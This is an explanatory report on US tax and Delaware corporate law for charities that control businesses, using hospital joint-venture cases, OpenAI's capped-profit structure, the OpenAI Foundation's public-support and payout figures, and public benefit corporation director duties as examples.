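Partners pay income tax on their shares of a partnership's profit, and the partnership pays none. Tax law also treats the partnership's activities as the partners' own. When the IRS applies the operational test to a charity that has joined a partnership, it therefore counts the partnership's business as the charity's. A corporation is a separate taxpayer, and its activities generally don't count as its stockholders'.

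A limited liability company (LLC) can fall on either side of this line. The IRS treats an LLC with several owners as a partnership unless the LLC elects to be taxed as a corporation. It normally ignores an LLC with a single owner and treats the LLC's business as the owner's.

In the IRS's *Private Letter Ruling 201503018* (2015), a university proposed to own a taxable software company. The IRS ruled that it would treat the company as a separate entity, so the company's activities would not harm the university's tax exemption and its income would not count as the university's. Nobody else can cite the ruling as precedent, and the IRS could decide differently about a subsidiary that existed only on paper.

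Suppose a charity owns 40 percent of a business that makes a profit of $100 million. The federal corporate tax rate is 21 percent.

| | Partnership | Corporation |
|---|---|---|
| Charity's share of the profit before tax | $40 million | $40 million |
| Tax on that share if the business is unrelated to the charity's purpose | $8.4 million, which the charity pays | $8.4 million, which the company pays |
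| Tax on that share if the business is substantially related to the purpose | None | $8.4 million, which the company pays |
| Whose activities the IRS considers for the charity's exemption | The charity's and the partnership's | Generally the charity's only |

For an unrelated business, the tax is the same whether the charity uses a partnership or a corporation, though a partner owes it even in a year when the partnership pays out nothing. For a related business, a corporation costs the charity $8.4 million more than a partnership. The charity may still prefer a corporation, because a large commercial business inside a partnership could endanger the charity's whole tax exemption.

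### Who must control a partnership with investors

The law on this question comes largely from decisions about hospitals. In the 1990s, many nonprofit hospitals needed money and formed joint ventures with for-profit chains, and the IRS had to decide whether the hospitals were still charities.

*Rev. Rul. 98-15* compares two imaginary charities that own hospitals, one of which keeps its tax exemption while the other loses it. Each puts its hospital and all its other operating assets into an LLC with a for-profit company, and the LLC counts as a partnership. Each charity gets a share of the LLC equal in value to what it put in and plans to spend its profits on health grants.

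| | Keeps its exemption | Loses its exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Board seats | Three for the charity, two for the company | Three each |
| Duty in the governing documents | The community's health comes before profit | No binding charitable duty |
| Day-to-day manager | An unrelated firm | A subsidiary of the for-profit partner |
| Renewal of the manager's contract | Both sides must agree | The manager alone decides |
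| Top executives | The board chooses them | The charity agrees to accept two people who used to work for the partner |

The charity that the IRS ruled against could not start a programme for its community without at least one vote from the company's side. Its directors would also get most of their information from executives with ties to the company. The IRS relied on all these facts together, so the ruling does not establish that an evenly split board is enough by itself for the IRS to rule against a charity.

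Partnership treatment also helped the winning charity remain a public charity. The care it provided through the LLC counted as its own activity, so hospital care was still its principal activity. If it had put the hospital into a corporation, that care would generally have been the corporation's activity, and the charity might have needed another basis for public charity status, such as broad public support.

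In the 1999 *Redlands* case, the Tax Court denied tax exemption to a nonprofit whose only activity was running a surgery centre in partnership with a for-profit company. The court based its decision on who controlled the centre, although the nonprofit had argued that the test should be whether the centre did charitable work. The for-profit side had its own financial interest and no obligation to put charity first, and the nonprofit had too little formal or informal control to ensure that the centre served charitable purposes. A federal appeals court agreed in 2001 and said the nonprofit had ceded "effective control".

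St. David's, a charity that owned a hospital in Austin, Texas, was in financial difficulty when it formed a partnership with the hospital chain HCA in 1996. St. David's contributed all its hospital facilities, and HCA contributed its Austin-area facilities. HCA appointed half the partnership's board, and an HCA subsidiary ran the hospitals day to day. After an audit in 1998, the IRS decided that St. David's was no longer a charity. St. David's paid the tax under protest and sued for a refund.

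The trial court ruled for St. David's without a trial and ordered the government to pay about $950,000 of the hospital system's legal costs. The appeals court set that decision aside and sent the case back in *St. David’s Health Care System v. United States of America* (Garza, 2003). It did not doubt that the hospitals did important charitable work, including free emergency care, but held that this did not settle the case. A court will presume that a venture substantially serves a for-profit partner's interest in profit if that partner has formal or effective control, and that it primarily serves the charity's purposes if the charity keeps control.

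Garza justified this test by pointing to the two sides' bargaining positions. St. David's needed the partnership to survive financially, whereas HCA only wanted to enter a new market. A charity in St. David's position might accept most of its partner's demands and could then be unable to put its mission first. The same worry applies to a charity that needs billions of dollars for computing power.

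According to The Austin Chronicle's *Naked City* (2003), the judges also questioned whether St. David's could really dissolve the partnership and go back to running its hospitals alone. A legal right to end a partnership gives a charity little power if everyone knows the charity can't use it in practice.

Mondaq's *Court Decision and IRS Revenue Ruling Provide Additional Support* reports that a jury upheld St. David's tax exemption in March 2004, finding that the charity had not ceded control even though HCA held half the board's votes. This was one jury's view of one agreement, so a charity that wants certainty would do better to keep a majority of the votes.

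**A charity can share more control when the venture is small.** Two months after the verdict, the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 2004-51* (2004) approved an example in which a university and a video company each own half of an LLC that trains schoolteachers by video link, and each appoints three of the six directors. The university alone approves the curriculum, materials and instructors, and sets the standard for passing. The company chooses the locations and approves staff such as camera operators.

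The university keeps its exemption because the venture is an insubstantial part of its activities. It also owes no tax on its share of the profit, since the training is substantially related to education and the university controls its content. By analogy, a university might share the board of a small AI venture equally with an investor if the university had the final say on safety and research. A charity whose main activity is the venture can rely on the ruling much less.

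The IRS has also applied these principles where there was no joint board. In *Determination Letter 201744019* (2017), it revoked the tax exemption of a nonprofit that owned a hospital but leased its operations to a for-profit company, because the arrangement produced substantial private benefit.

### How a charity pays tax on money from its company

Section 512(b) of the tax code excludes dividends from a charity's unrelated business income, whatever share of the company the charity owns, because the company has already paid tax on its profits. The section also excludes most gains from selling shares. A private foundation would normally owe the 1.39 percent investment tax on those gains.

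Interest, royalties and most rent from land and buildings are also tax-free for a charity if they come from an unrelated company. The company can deduct these payments from its taxable profit, which it can't do with dividends. Without a special rule, a charity could lend money or license patents to its own company, and the company could pay out its profits untaxed as interest or royalties.

Section 512(b)(13) closes this gap for companies that a charity controls. The charity must count interest, annuities, royalties and rent from such a company as taxable income, to the extent that the payments reduce the company's own unrelated income. *Internal Revenue Code § 512* defines control of a corporation as ownership of more than 50 percent of the stock "by vote or value", and control of a partnership as ownership of more than 50 percent of the profits or capital.

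Suppose a charity owns 60 percent of a company whose business is unrelated to its purpose. The company makes $100 million before it pays the charity a $30 million royalty. The company deducts the royalty and pays 21 percent tax on the other $70 million, or $14.7 million. The charity pays 21 percent tax on the royalty, or $6.3 million. The total is $21 million, the same as the company would have paid without the royalty. If the charity owned only 50 percent, it would owe no tax on the royalty, and the total would be $14.7 million.

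Because the rule defines control "by vote or value", a charity that owns a quarter of a mission-driven company's value but holds the shares that elect the whole board probably has control. It would therefore be wise for the charity to take its money as dividends or by selling shares. It might also be able to argue for a lower tax on royalties, since the tax depends on how much of the company's income would be unrelated if the company were itself exempt and had the charity's purposes. If building safe AI directly advances those purposes, some of the company's income may be related, and royalties paid out of it would escape the tax, though the IRS might well disagree.

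### OpenAI's structure from 2019 to 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, and its founders expected to pay for its research with donations. By 2018 its board had concluded that donations would never cover the computing power OpenAI needed. In 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" business under the charity's control. Aprill and colleagues describe four layers in the resulting structure.

| Layer | Part in control | Tax treatment |
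|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Inc., the charity | Its board controlled everything below | Exempt from income tax |
| OpenAI GP LLC | Belonged entirely to the charity; ran both businesses below | Ignored for tax and treated as part of the charity |
| OpenAI LP, a limited partnership | Took money from investors and gave employees a stake, with capped returns | Partnership |
| OpenAI LLC, the operating company | OpenAI LP owned most of it and Microsoft owned 49 percent | Elected to be a corporation and paid its own tax |

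The charity controlled OpenAI LP through OpenAI GP LLC, its general partner. In a limited partnership, the general partner runs the business, while the limited partners put in money and have little say. Investors in OpenAI LP therefore could not outvote the charity, however much they invested. The charity avoided the evenly split board that had caused trouble for the hospitals, and it could rely on the presumption in *St. David's* that a charity in control is pursuing its own purposes.

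OpenAI told the IRS in its annual return that the partnership agreement also put exempt purposes ahead of the other partners' profits and barred activities that would endanger the charity's tax exemption. Contracts with the charity had to be at arm's length or on terms that favoured it. The operating company's agreement advised investors to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", and they accepted that the business might never make a profit and had no duty to do so.

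Aprill and colleagues point out that these terms echo the 2004 ruling, even though that ruling concerned an LLC that counted as a partnership and so did not bind OpenAI. The distinction probably mattered little in practice for OpenAI LP, because the 1998 ruling attributes any partnership's activities to its partners, and Garza expressly used "partnership" to include limited partnerships. The charity would have taken a serious risk by omitting those terms.

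The operating company was an LLC under state law but was taxed as a corporation. It therefore paid tax on its own profits and acted as a "blocker," stopping unrelated business income from flowing up through OpenAI LP to the charity. Because it was an LLC, its owners could agree to let a manager run it instead of an elected board. OpenAI GP LLC was that manager, so Microsoft's 49 percent did not give Microsoft control.

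The charity could manage the operating company without owning most of it. Its tax return stated that the company was not a controlled entity under section 512(b)(13). Aprill and colleagues infer from this that the charity's stake was 50 percent or less. If so, the charity would have received any interest or royalties from the company tax-free. A charity that elects the board of an ordinary stock corporation would find it harder to argue that it does not control the company under this section, because votes count towards the 50 percent.

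Investors and employees could earn only up to a fixed cap, and anything above it belonged to the charity. Later investors were to have lower caps. In a hypothetical case, an investor who put in $100 million with a cap of ten times that amount could receive at most $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have earned $5 billion, the charity would get the other $4 billion. The caps supported the argument that private benefit was incidental to the mission, but they would not have affected the business's incentives until profits were enormous.

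OpenAI's charity moved some of its assets into the new business in 2019, which raised the question of whether it received fair value in return. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, arguing that OpenAI had failed to protect its charitable assets and was violating its tax-exempt status. OpenAI's lawyers replied in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the charity had received a capped stake worth the assets' fair market value, according to an independent valuation, as well as the right to everything above the caps. The letter gives no figure for the assets or the stake, so a reader can't check whether the exchange was fair.

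The lawyers also argued that giving employees stakes in the company was a legitimate way to attract the people who could carry out the mission. They compared OpenAI to the Mozilla Foundation, a charity that controls the company behind the Firefox browser. The comparison supports the point that a charity may control a profitable business. However, the Mozilla Foundation owns all of its company, whereas OpenAI had outside investors with billions of dollars at stake, and any benefit to those investors has to be incidental to the charitable purpose.

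Aprill and colleagues think OpenAI took great care to protect its tax exemption and its purpose, but they stress that this protection depended on the directors' willingness to use it. The board used its power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, though he returned within days. They also note that no easily measurable outcome would show whether the business was putting profit first. It is harder to check whether an AI company has been careful enough than whether a company has paid out its operating income, as the Newman's Own exception requires.

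Investors also had power because the charity needed their money. In its letter to the attorney general, OpenAI acknowledged that many potential investors had declined to invest because the structure did not offer conventional equity. Those who did invest had made their money conditional on changes to the structure. This looks much like the unequal bargaining that worried the court in *St. David's*, even though OpenAI's investors had no votes on the charity's board. OpenAI replaced the capped-profit structure in October 2025.

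## Can a charity stay a public charity when its wealth is company stock?

A charity whose wealth is company stock can stay a public charity, because the public support tests depend on where its income came from over five years. The tests don't count the value of its assets or its profit from selling shares. A charity with $167 billion of stock can pass with a few million dollars in gifts, which is roughly the OpenAI Foundation's position. However, a large dividend could turn the same charity into a private foundation.

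### The two public support tests

Charities that live mainly on gifts and grants use what this report calls the donation test, from section 170(b)(1)(A)(vi) of the tax code. A charity that passes it is a public charity under section 509(a)(1). The calculation is on Schedule A of the annual IRS return, and OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 contains a completed copy. Each figure in the calculation is a total for the current tax year and the four years before it.

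1. The charity works out its total support: gifts, grants, membership fees, interest, dividends, rents, royalties, net income from unrelated business and most other income.
2. It takes 2 percent of that total. This is the most that can count as public support from any one donor, though governments and other publicly supported charities are exempt from the cap.
3. It adds up its gifts, grants and membership fees with the cap applied. The result is its public support.
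4. It divides public support by total support. One-third or more is a pass.

Both figures exclude what the charity earns from its charitable work, such as course fees, and its gains from selling shares and other capital assets. They also exclude "unusual grants", which are large, unexpected gifts that would distort the result.

A charity with less than one-third public support can still pass the test with 10 percent or more if the facts and circumstances show that it is publicly supported. It has to keep trying to attract money from the public or government. The IRS also considers whether its board represents the wider community and whether the public can use its services. A charity whose endowment came from a few people will find it harder to show that it is publicly supported.

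A charity that passes the public support test one year remains a public charity the next, so it becomes a private foundation only if it fails two years in a row. A new charity doesn't face the test in its first five years.

Charities that earn a lot from their work, such as theatres, tend to use the section 509(a)(2) test (the "sales test"). They must get more than one-third of their support from gifts, membership fees and sales related to their mission, and no more than one-third from investments and unrelated business. Sales to any one customer count toward the first third only up to $5,000 or 1 percent of the year's support, whichever is greater. Gifts from insiders, who include most very large donors, do not count toward it at all. The sales test has no 10 percent fallback. Its limit on investment income makes it a poor fit for a charity whose company pays large dividends.

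### A worked example

Over five years, a charity receives $47 million in small gifts and government grants and $103 million from one donor. The table applies the donation test to this charity, then adds $850 million from a company whose shares the charity owns.

| Income over five years | Total support | Cap per donor | Public support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts and grants only | $150 million | $3 million | $50 million | 33.3%, a pass |
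| With $850 million in dividends | $1 billion | $20 million | $67 million | 6.7%, below both thresholds |
| With $850 million in gains on share sales instead | $150 million | $3 million | $50 million | 33.3%, a pass |

The dividends add $850 million to total support, but they raise the cap enough for only $17 million more of the large gift to count as public support. With $437.5 million in dividends, the charity's public support would fall to exactly 10 percent of the total, and with any more it would fail the fallback test too.

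The same charity fails the sales test even if it receives no dividends. The donor of the $103 million is an insider, so only the other $47 million counts, which is 31.3 percent of the $150 million total.

Section 509(d) of the tax code excludes capital gains from a charity's support. A plausible reason is that one sale can release a gain that built up over decades, and counting it would push charities in and out of private foundation status for reasons unrelated to who supports them. But a charity that collects an $850 million dividend risks its public charity status, while one that makes an $850 million gain by selling shares does not, even though the dividend brings in no more cash. If a charity keeps its shares as they rise in price, the increase does not count as income.

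Shares received as a gift are different because they count as support at their market value on the day of the gift. Suppose a charity has raised $50 million from small donors, and a technology founder gives it $1 billion in stock. Total support is now $1.05 billion, the cap is $21 million, and public support is $71 million, or 6.8 percent. The charity fails the public support test unless it can treat the stock as an unusual grant, which is hard to argue if the founder created the charity or already gives to it regularly.

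### The OpenAI Foundation's figures

Aprill, a tax scholar at UCLA's law school, concludes in her 2026 paper that OpenAI's charity still qualifies as a public charity after the October 2025 reorganisation. Some commentators had speculated that the reorganisation turned it into a private foundation.

The charity's 2024 return, which Altman signed in November 2025, supports the same conclusion. The charity completed the schedule for the donation test. Fundraising bodies for state universities and community trusts also use that schedule, but the charity is neither, so it is presumably claiming to be publicly supported under section 170(b)(1)(A)(vi).

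| | Gifts and grants received | Interest and similar income |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $2,661,461 | $96,633 |
| 2021 | $3,066 | $8,662 |
| 2022 | $1,611 | $42,874 |
| 2023 | $5,023,159 | $340,089 |
| 2024 | $4,433 | $686,838 |
| Total | $7,693,730 | $1,175,096 |

Total support was $8,868,826, and OpenAI counted all the gifts as public support. Public support was therefore 86.75 percent of the total, far above the one-third threshold but down from 98.78 percent on the previous year's return.

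The percentage is weaker evidence of wide public backing than it looks. Nearly all the money arrived in 2020 and 2023. The cap was about $177,000 per donor, and OpenAI reported no gifts above it. The $5 million from 2023 must therefore have come from at least 29 donors, or partly from governments or public charities, which are exempt from the cap. The public return doesn't name the sources. A wealthy person can also give through a donor-advised fund, and the IRS has long treated such gifts as coming from the public charity that runs the fund.

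The same return lists total assets of $14.7 million at the end of 2024, with nothing entered for investments. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's 2025 return, which valued its equity in OpenAI at about $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares at about $26.8 billion. The Times described the foundation as the country's largest charity by estimated assets and as "not private".

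This increase in assets does not by itself change the support percentage. The natural reading is that the charity exchanged one investment, its old interest in the business, for another, the shares. Any gain on that exchange would be a capital gain, which does not count as support. If the IRS instead treated the shares as a $130 billion gift from a single donor, public support would fall to about 2 percent.

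### How the foundation could lose its status

The 2023 gifts stay in the five-year window through the 2027 return. The 2026 return covers 2022 to 2026 and includes about $5.03 million in gifts and $1.07 million in interest from 2022 to 2024. If the foundation received no other gifts, its total support could be at most $15.09 million for gifts to make up one-third of it, which would leave room for only about $9 million in interest and dividends in 2025 and 2026 combined.

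That is roughly 0.005 percent of the value of its holdings. A bank balance of $225 million would earn the same amount in a year at 4 percent interest.

Suppose the foundation needs $1 billion in cash for grants in 2026 and has no other new income in 2025 or 2026. Its result depends almost entirely on how it gets the money.

| Source of the $1 billion | Effect on the calculation | Public support |
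|---|---|---|
| Dividend from OpenAI's business | Adds to total support only | 0.5% |
| Gift from OpenAI's business | Adds to total support; counts as public support only up to the cap | 2.5% |
| Gain from selling shares | None | 82.5% |

OpenAI's business is unlikely to pay a dividend soon. Denar.mk's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*, a Macedonian summary of reporting by The Information, puts its expected cash burn for the year at $45 billion. The foundation will probably have to sell shares, which is also the safest course for its tax status. A stock market listing would make selling easier, and OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026).

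The foundation will still earn interest on the proceeds until it spends them. It can offset the interest by raising money, because a charity with no other income passes the one-third test if its public support is at least half its investment income. If it earned $30 million in interest over five years, $15 million from small donors or other public charities would be enough. An organisation this rich and well connected could surely raise that, so its public charity status seems at risk only if nobody monitors it.

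### What would change if it became a private foundation

If the OpenAI Foundation became a private foundation, it could not keep its present control of OpenAI. It appoints the company's whole board, and under the 20 percent cap on voting stock it would have to give up most of that power to people unconnected with it. It might be able to keep its ordinary shares, so the main loss could be control rather than money.

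The foundation's deadline for reducing its holdings would be unclear. Section 4943 allows five years when a change in a foundation's holdings, other than a purchase by it or an insider, puts it over the limit. Five years seems a fair reading for the OpenAI Foundation, because it would not have bought anything. But the rule does not mention a foundation whose tax class changes while its holdings stay the same, so a charity in this position would want an IRS ruling before relying on the five years. The possible extension to ten years probably wouldn't help, because it is meant for unusually large gifts and bequests.

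Reclassification would also require the charity to pay out about 5 percent of its investment assets each year. The amount depends on which valuation of its stake is used.

| Value of the holdings | Where the value comes from | 5 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| $130 billion | OpenAI's figure from October 2025 | $6.5 billion |
| $167 billion | End of 2025, including rights to more shares | $8.35 billion |
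| $325 billion | 26 percent of a company worth $1.25 trillion | $16.25 billion |

The last row is a rough estimate. OpenAI is trying to raise money at the $1.25 trillion valuation, according to Denar.mk, and the foundation's 26 percent stake dates from October 2025. New share sales will probably have diluted it since.

A private foundation has until the end of the following year to make each year's payout. If it misses the deadline, it owes a tax of 30 percent of the shortfall, and a further 100 percent of whatever it still fails to distribute. A foundation that was required to distribute $8.35 billion and distributed $1 billion would owe an initial tax of about $2.2 billion. It would also owe the 1.39 percent tax on its investment income.

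The foundation's one possible defence would be to claim that its OpenAI shares are a program-related investment. Such investments are also excluded from the assets on which the 5 percent payout is calculated, so if the IRS accepted the claim, the foundation could keep control and owe no payout on the shares. Its plan to fund grants from the shares would count against the claim.

To return to public charity status, a private foundation normally has to notify the IRS and then meet one of the public charity tests for 60 months in a row.

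### How much the foundation gives

In 2024 OpenAI's charity made $7.6 million in grants and had one employee. It made its first large round of grants in December 2025. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reported that the $40.5 million went to 208 organisations for work such as technology training for young people, mental health support for veterans and AI literacy. The average grant was about $195,000. Grants for the whole of 2025 came to about $41 million, a figure also given in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

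The plans for 2026 are much bigger. In March the foundation pledged $1 billion, which Fortune (2026) described as money for health research and for reducing AI's harm to jobs, the economy and mental health, especially children's. By June, Inside Philanthropy could list these parts of the programme:

- $9.5 million in further community grants, with another $50 million planned for later in the year
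- $100 million for life sciences, with a focus on Alzheimer's disease
- more than $130 million for "AI resilience", which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on children
- an initial $250 million for work on the economic effects of AI

These add up to about $540 million, much of which was still only planned in June. By early December the foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times report.

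The $41 million from 2025 can't fairly be compared with a full year's 5 percent, because the foundation held its new shares for only the last two months of that year. 2026 is a better comparison. A grant programme of $1 billion is 0.6 percent of the $167 billion the foundation held at the start of that year, or about an eighth of what a private foundation of that size would have to distribute.

The foundation has also committed $25 billion to curing diseases and AI resilience. It would spend that in about three years at $8.35 billion a year. Over ten years, it would spend 1.5 percent of its current assets annually, well short of the 5 percent required of private foundations. OpenAI declined to give The Chronicle of Philanthropy a timeline, so it is unclear whether the commitment would meet that standard.

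### Should the foundation have to pay out 5 percent?

Critics think tax class shouldn't exempt a grantmaker of this size from the rule. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation in California, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the first round was "an embarrassingly small amount of money to commit to nonprofits". Critics called a $2 million programme for research on AI's harms "grantwashing", meaning that small grants might compromise independent researchers and leave the largest risks unaddressed. Catherine Bracy of the nonprofit TechEquity objected to the foundation's dependence on the company and thought the foundation would be a corporate social responsibility programme whether it spent $50 million or $50 billion.

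The critics' best argument rests on the reason for distinguishing public charities from private foundations. Congress left most public charities free of a payout rule, and one justification is that a charity that needs new gifts every year has to satisfy its donors. The OpenAI Foundation received $4,433 in gifts in 2024. Donors can't influence a charity with $167 billion by withholding that amount, so the foundation lacks the usual check even though it passes the test meant to detect that check.

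Taxpayers also have an interest. OpenAI's and Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away large amounts of stock once their companies go public. UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire* explains that such donors can deduct the full market value of the stock and never pay tax on its rise in value. Several members of Congress have objected to the lost revenue. Since the public loses that revenue immediately, it is reasonable to want the charitable work to follow soon. The argument is weaker for the OpenAI Foundation, because its present shares replaced its own earlier stake in the business and did not come from a donor who took a deduction. But the foundation doesn't normally pay tax on its gains, which is also a public subsidy.

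A 5 percent rule would make the foundation less dependent on one company, since it would have to sell some shares every year. The Eyes on OpenAI coalition, which has more than 60 member organisations, wants the foundation to diversify in case AI valuations collapse. The directors who would decide this have a conflict of interest, because all but one of them are also voting members of the company's board, and a company preparing to list its shares may not want its largest charitable shareholder to sell.

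However, selling shares early can be expensive. OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025 and was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion about a year later. A foundation that had sold 5 percent of its shares at the earlier price would have given up much of the increase on those shares, and it will still need money to cure diseases in ten years. But the price can also fall while the foundation waits. OpenAI had been aiming for $1.4 trillion shortly before it sought $1.25 trillion.

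The foundation also isn't ready to spend $8 billion a year well. In June 2026 it was still looking for an executive director and had only just begun to hire staff. It would have to give away more than a thousand times its 2024 grants, and would probably give very large sums to a few institutions. This is a good reason to start gradually, but not to exempt the foundation permanently, since it can hire people.

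OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that nonprofit control would keep charitable funding "commensurate with the PBC's revenues and profits". This promise can't take the place of a legal minimum because it sets no percentage, so both a small and a large programme would satisfy it. Grants of $1 billion would be about 3 percent of the $35 billion in revenue that OpenAI had forecast for 2026. Because the company is spending more cash than it takes in, any grant would be more than commensurate with its profits.

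A legal minimum also doesn't guarantee that money reaches independent charities. Elon Musk's private foundation, which is subject to the 5 percent rule, gave away nearly $400 million in 2025, according to JawaPos's *Donasi Yayasan Musk Capai Rp 7,29 Triliun* (2026), an Indonesian summary of a Fortune article. More than three-quarters of that went to other nonprofits Musk had founded, including over $310 million to one that runs a school in Texas. Another $20 million went into a donor-advised fund. The total was about 2.5 percent of the foundation's $16 billion in assets, but this doesn't prove a violation, because a foundation can make up a shortfall the following year. The OpenAI Foundation's first round went to more than 200 outside organisations, so it did better than Musk's foundation at giving to independent charities.

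Aprill thinks the OpenAI Foundation is rightly classed as a public charity but has concerns about some of the current rules for both public charities and private foundations. Congress could change the rules without reclassifying any charity. Some public charities already have a minimum payout. A supporting organisation with the loosest kind of tie to the charity it serves must generally distribute 85 percent of its adjusted net income or 3.5 percent of its investment assets, whichever is greater. Congress could apply a similar rule to any public charity that has a very large endowment and raises almost nothing from the public. At 3.5 percent, the OpenAI Foundation would have to distribute about $5.8 billion a year on assets of $167 billion, and it could keep control of the company.

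## What must the directors of a public benefit corporation do?

The directors of a Delaware PBC must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of others whom the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. The statute sets no weights for the three, and it protects almost any decision that informed directors make without a personal stake in the outcome. It frees directors from having to put stockholders first, but it does much less to make them prioritize the mission.

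### The rule for an ordinary corporation

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must try to increase its long-term value for the benefit of its stockholders. *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026), a Delaware Court of Chancery ruling, quotes an earlier decision that calls stockholders the "residual claimants". They own whatever is left after the company has paid its workers, lenders, suppliers and taxes. Directors may help other groups only as a way to increase the corporation's value for stockholders. For example, a board can raise engineers' pay because well-paid engineers stay longer, but not purely out of kindness if it admits that stockholders will never gain from it.

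In practice, directors have wide discretion. The "long term" has no fixed length, and under the business judgment rule, courts defer to most decisions by boards that are careful and have no conflicts of interest. Suppose an ordinary AI company delays a new model by three months for safety tests and loses $150 million in sales. The directors can argue that a serious accident would have cost the company far more in lawsuits and lost customers. A stockholder who sued over the delay would almost certainly lose, even if the directors privately cared more about the public than about the lawsuits.

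Directors have less discretion when they sell control of the company. Under *Revlon*, a 1986 decision of the Delaware Supreme Court, they must then seek the best value reasonably available for the stockholders. Directors gain little by appealing to the long term in a cash sale, because the stockholders will have no stake in the company's future.

Courts also review a sale of control more closely. Under "enhanced scrutiny", they ask whether the directors pursued a reasonable goal by reasonable means. Cook explains that a sale can bring out greed and other motives that lead even independent directors astray. The test doesn't prescribe particular steps, and judges may not simply replace the board's choice with their own.

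Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware whom Cook quotes, said that under *Revlon* the board of a company with a mission cannot consider which bidder would treat employees, customers, communities or the environment best. In his words, "Dollars for stockholders is the only end that may be considered", unless another law prevents this.

### Where directors' discretion ends: eBay v. Newmark

A dispute over the classified advertising site craigslist shows that a board can also go too far without selling the company. In 2007, eBay owned 28.4 percent of craigslist and was one of only three stockholders, according to FindLaw's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*. That June, eBay launched a rival site in the United States. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster, who ran craigslist as directors, responded with three measures:

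- A "poison pill", which is a plan to dilute a stockholder who crosses a set limit on share ownership.
- An offer tied to a right of first refusal, which would let craigslist buy a stockholder's shares before anyone else could.
- A staggered board, on which the directors' terms end in different years.

The staggered board took away eBay's power to elect a director by itself. Under cumulative voting, a stockholder can put all its votes behind one candidate. With three seats open, eBay's 28.4% stake gives it 85.2 votes (28.4 times 3) for every hundred shares outstanding. The other stockholders have 214.8, or only 71.6 for each of three candidates, so eBay can always win a seat. With only one seat open each year, eBay loses by 28.4 to 71.6.

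In 2010, the Court of Chancery cancelled craigslist's poison pill and right of first refusal because the directors had breached their duties to eBay (Brady, 2010, *Court of Chancery Rescinds craigslist's Poison Pill and Right of First Refusal*). According to the law firm Potter Anderson's summary, *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, the court let the staggered board stand because the directors had a legitimate business reason for it, which was to keep a competitor away from confidential information.

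The court rejected the argument that craigslist could use such defences to preserve its unusual corporate culture. The judge, William Chandler, held that directors who choose a for-profit corporation must promote its value for the stockholders. *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* (2017) quotes him as saying that "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." Morris James' *eBay Domestic Holdings Inc. v. Newmark* (2010) warns people who want to run a company as a hobby to be careful whose money they take.

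The decision is narrower than that line suggests. Chandler struck down two defences against a minority stockholder, but he did not order craigslist to charge more for its advertisements. If the directors had claimed that a generous service would bring in more users and eventually more money, the business judgment rule would probably have protected the service. A PBC's directors can say openly that they are sacrificing stockholders' money for something else, while directors of an ordinary corporation take a risk if they say so.

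### What the PBC statute requires

Under section 362 of the Delaware Code, a PBC must name its specific public benefit in its charter and operate "in a responsible and sustainable manner". So that investors know what they are buying, every stock certificate and notice of a stockholders' meeting must state conspicuously that the company is a PBC. A company whose name doesn't include "PBC" or a similar label must generally also tell people who buy shares from it that it is a PBC, though companies registered with the federal securities regulator are exempt.

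The balancing duty in section 365(a) applies to everything the board manages, including products, pay and safety as well as mergers. An AI company's directors would have to consider users, workers and perhaps people whom a dangerous model could harm, even if those people had never dealt with the company. The statute doesn't define who is "materially affected", so the board must also decide that.

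Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to the people whom the public benefit is meant to help, or to others whom the company's conduct affects. If a PBC promises to protect the public from unsafe AI, a member of the public can't sue its directors for breach of duty. The right to enforce the balancing duty belongs to stockholders with a large enough stake, under section 367.

The second part is a safe harbour. A director who makes a decision that involves balancing satisfies his fiduciary duties if the decision passes all these tests:

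1. The director was informed.
2. The director was disinterested, so he had no personal stake that conflicted with the company's interests.
3. The decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

The last test is very easy to pass. Cook reads it as a ban on waste, which under Delaware law means the company gives something away and gets nothing at all in return. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes section 365(b) as a statutory business judgment rule. An informed director with no conflict of interest can therefore give the mission a great deal of weight or very little.

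Section 365(c) makes it easier for founders and executives to qualify as disinterested. Owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest when a director makes a balancing decision, unless it would create one in an ordinary corporation. A founder with $5 billion in shares can therefore vote as a disinterested director on whether to delay a profitable product, even though he has a financial interest in the outcome. Without this rule, few technology companies could use their existing boards for such decisions.

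The same section limits what directors may have to pay. Delaware lets a corporation's charter exempt directors from damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under Section 365(c), a failure to balance is neither disloyalty nor bad faith unless there is a conflict of interest or the charter sets a stricter rule. Suppose a PBC's directors forget about the mission when they approve a contract, and a court finds that the mistake cost the company $50 million. If the charter contains the usual protection and none of the directors had a conflict, they would pay nothing. A court could still order the company to change course, because the protection covers only money damages.

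Under section 366, a PBC must also report to its stockholders at least once every two years on the public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. The report must contain the board's objectives, the standards the board chose for measuring progress, facts about the results, and an assessment of how well the company did.

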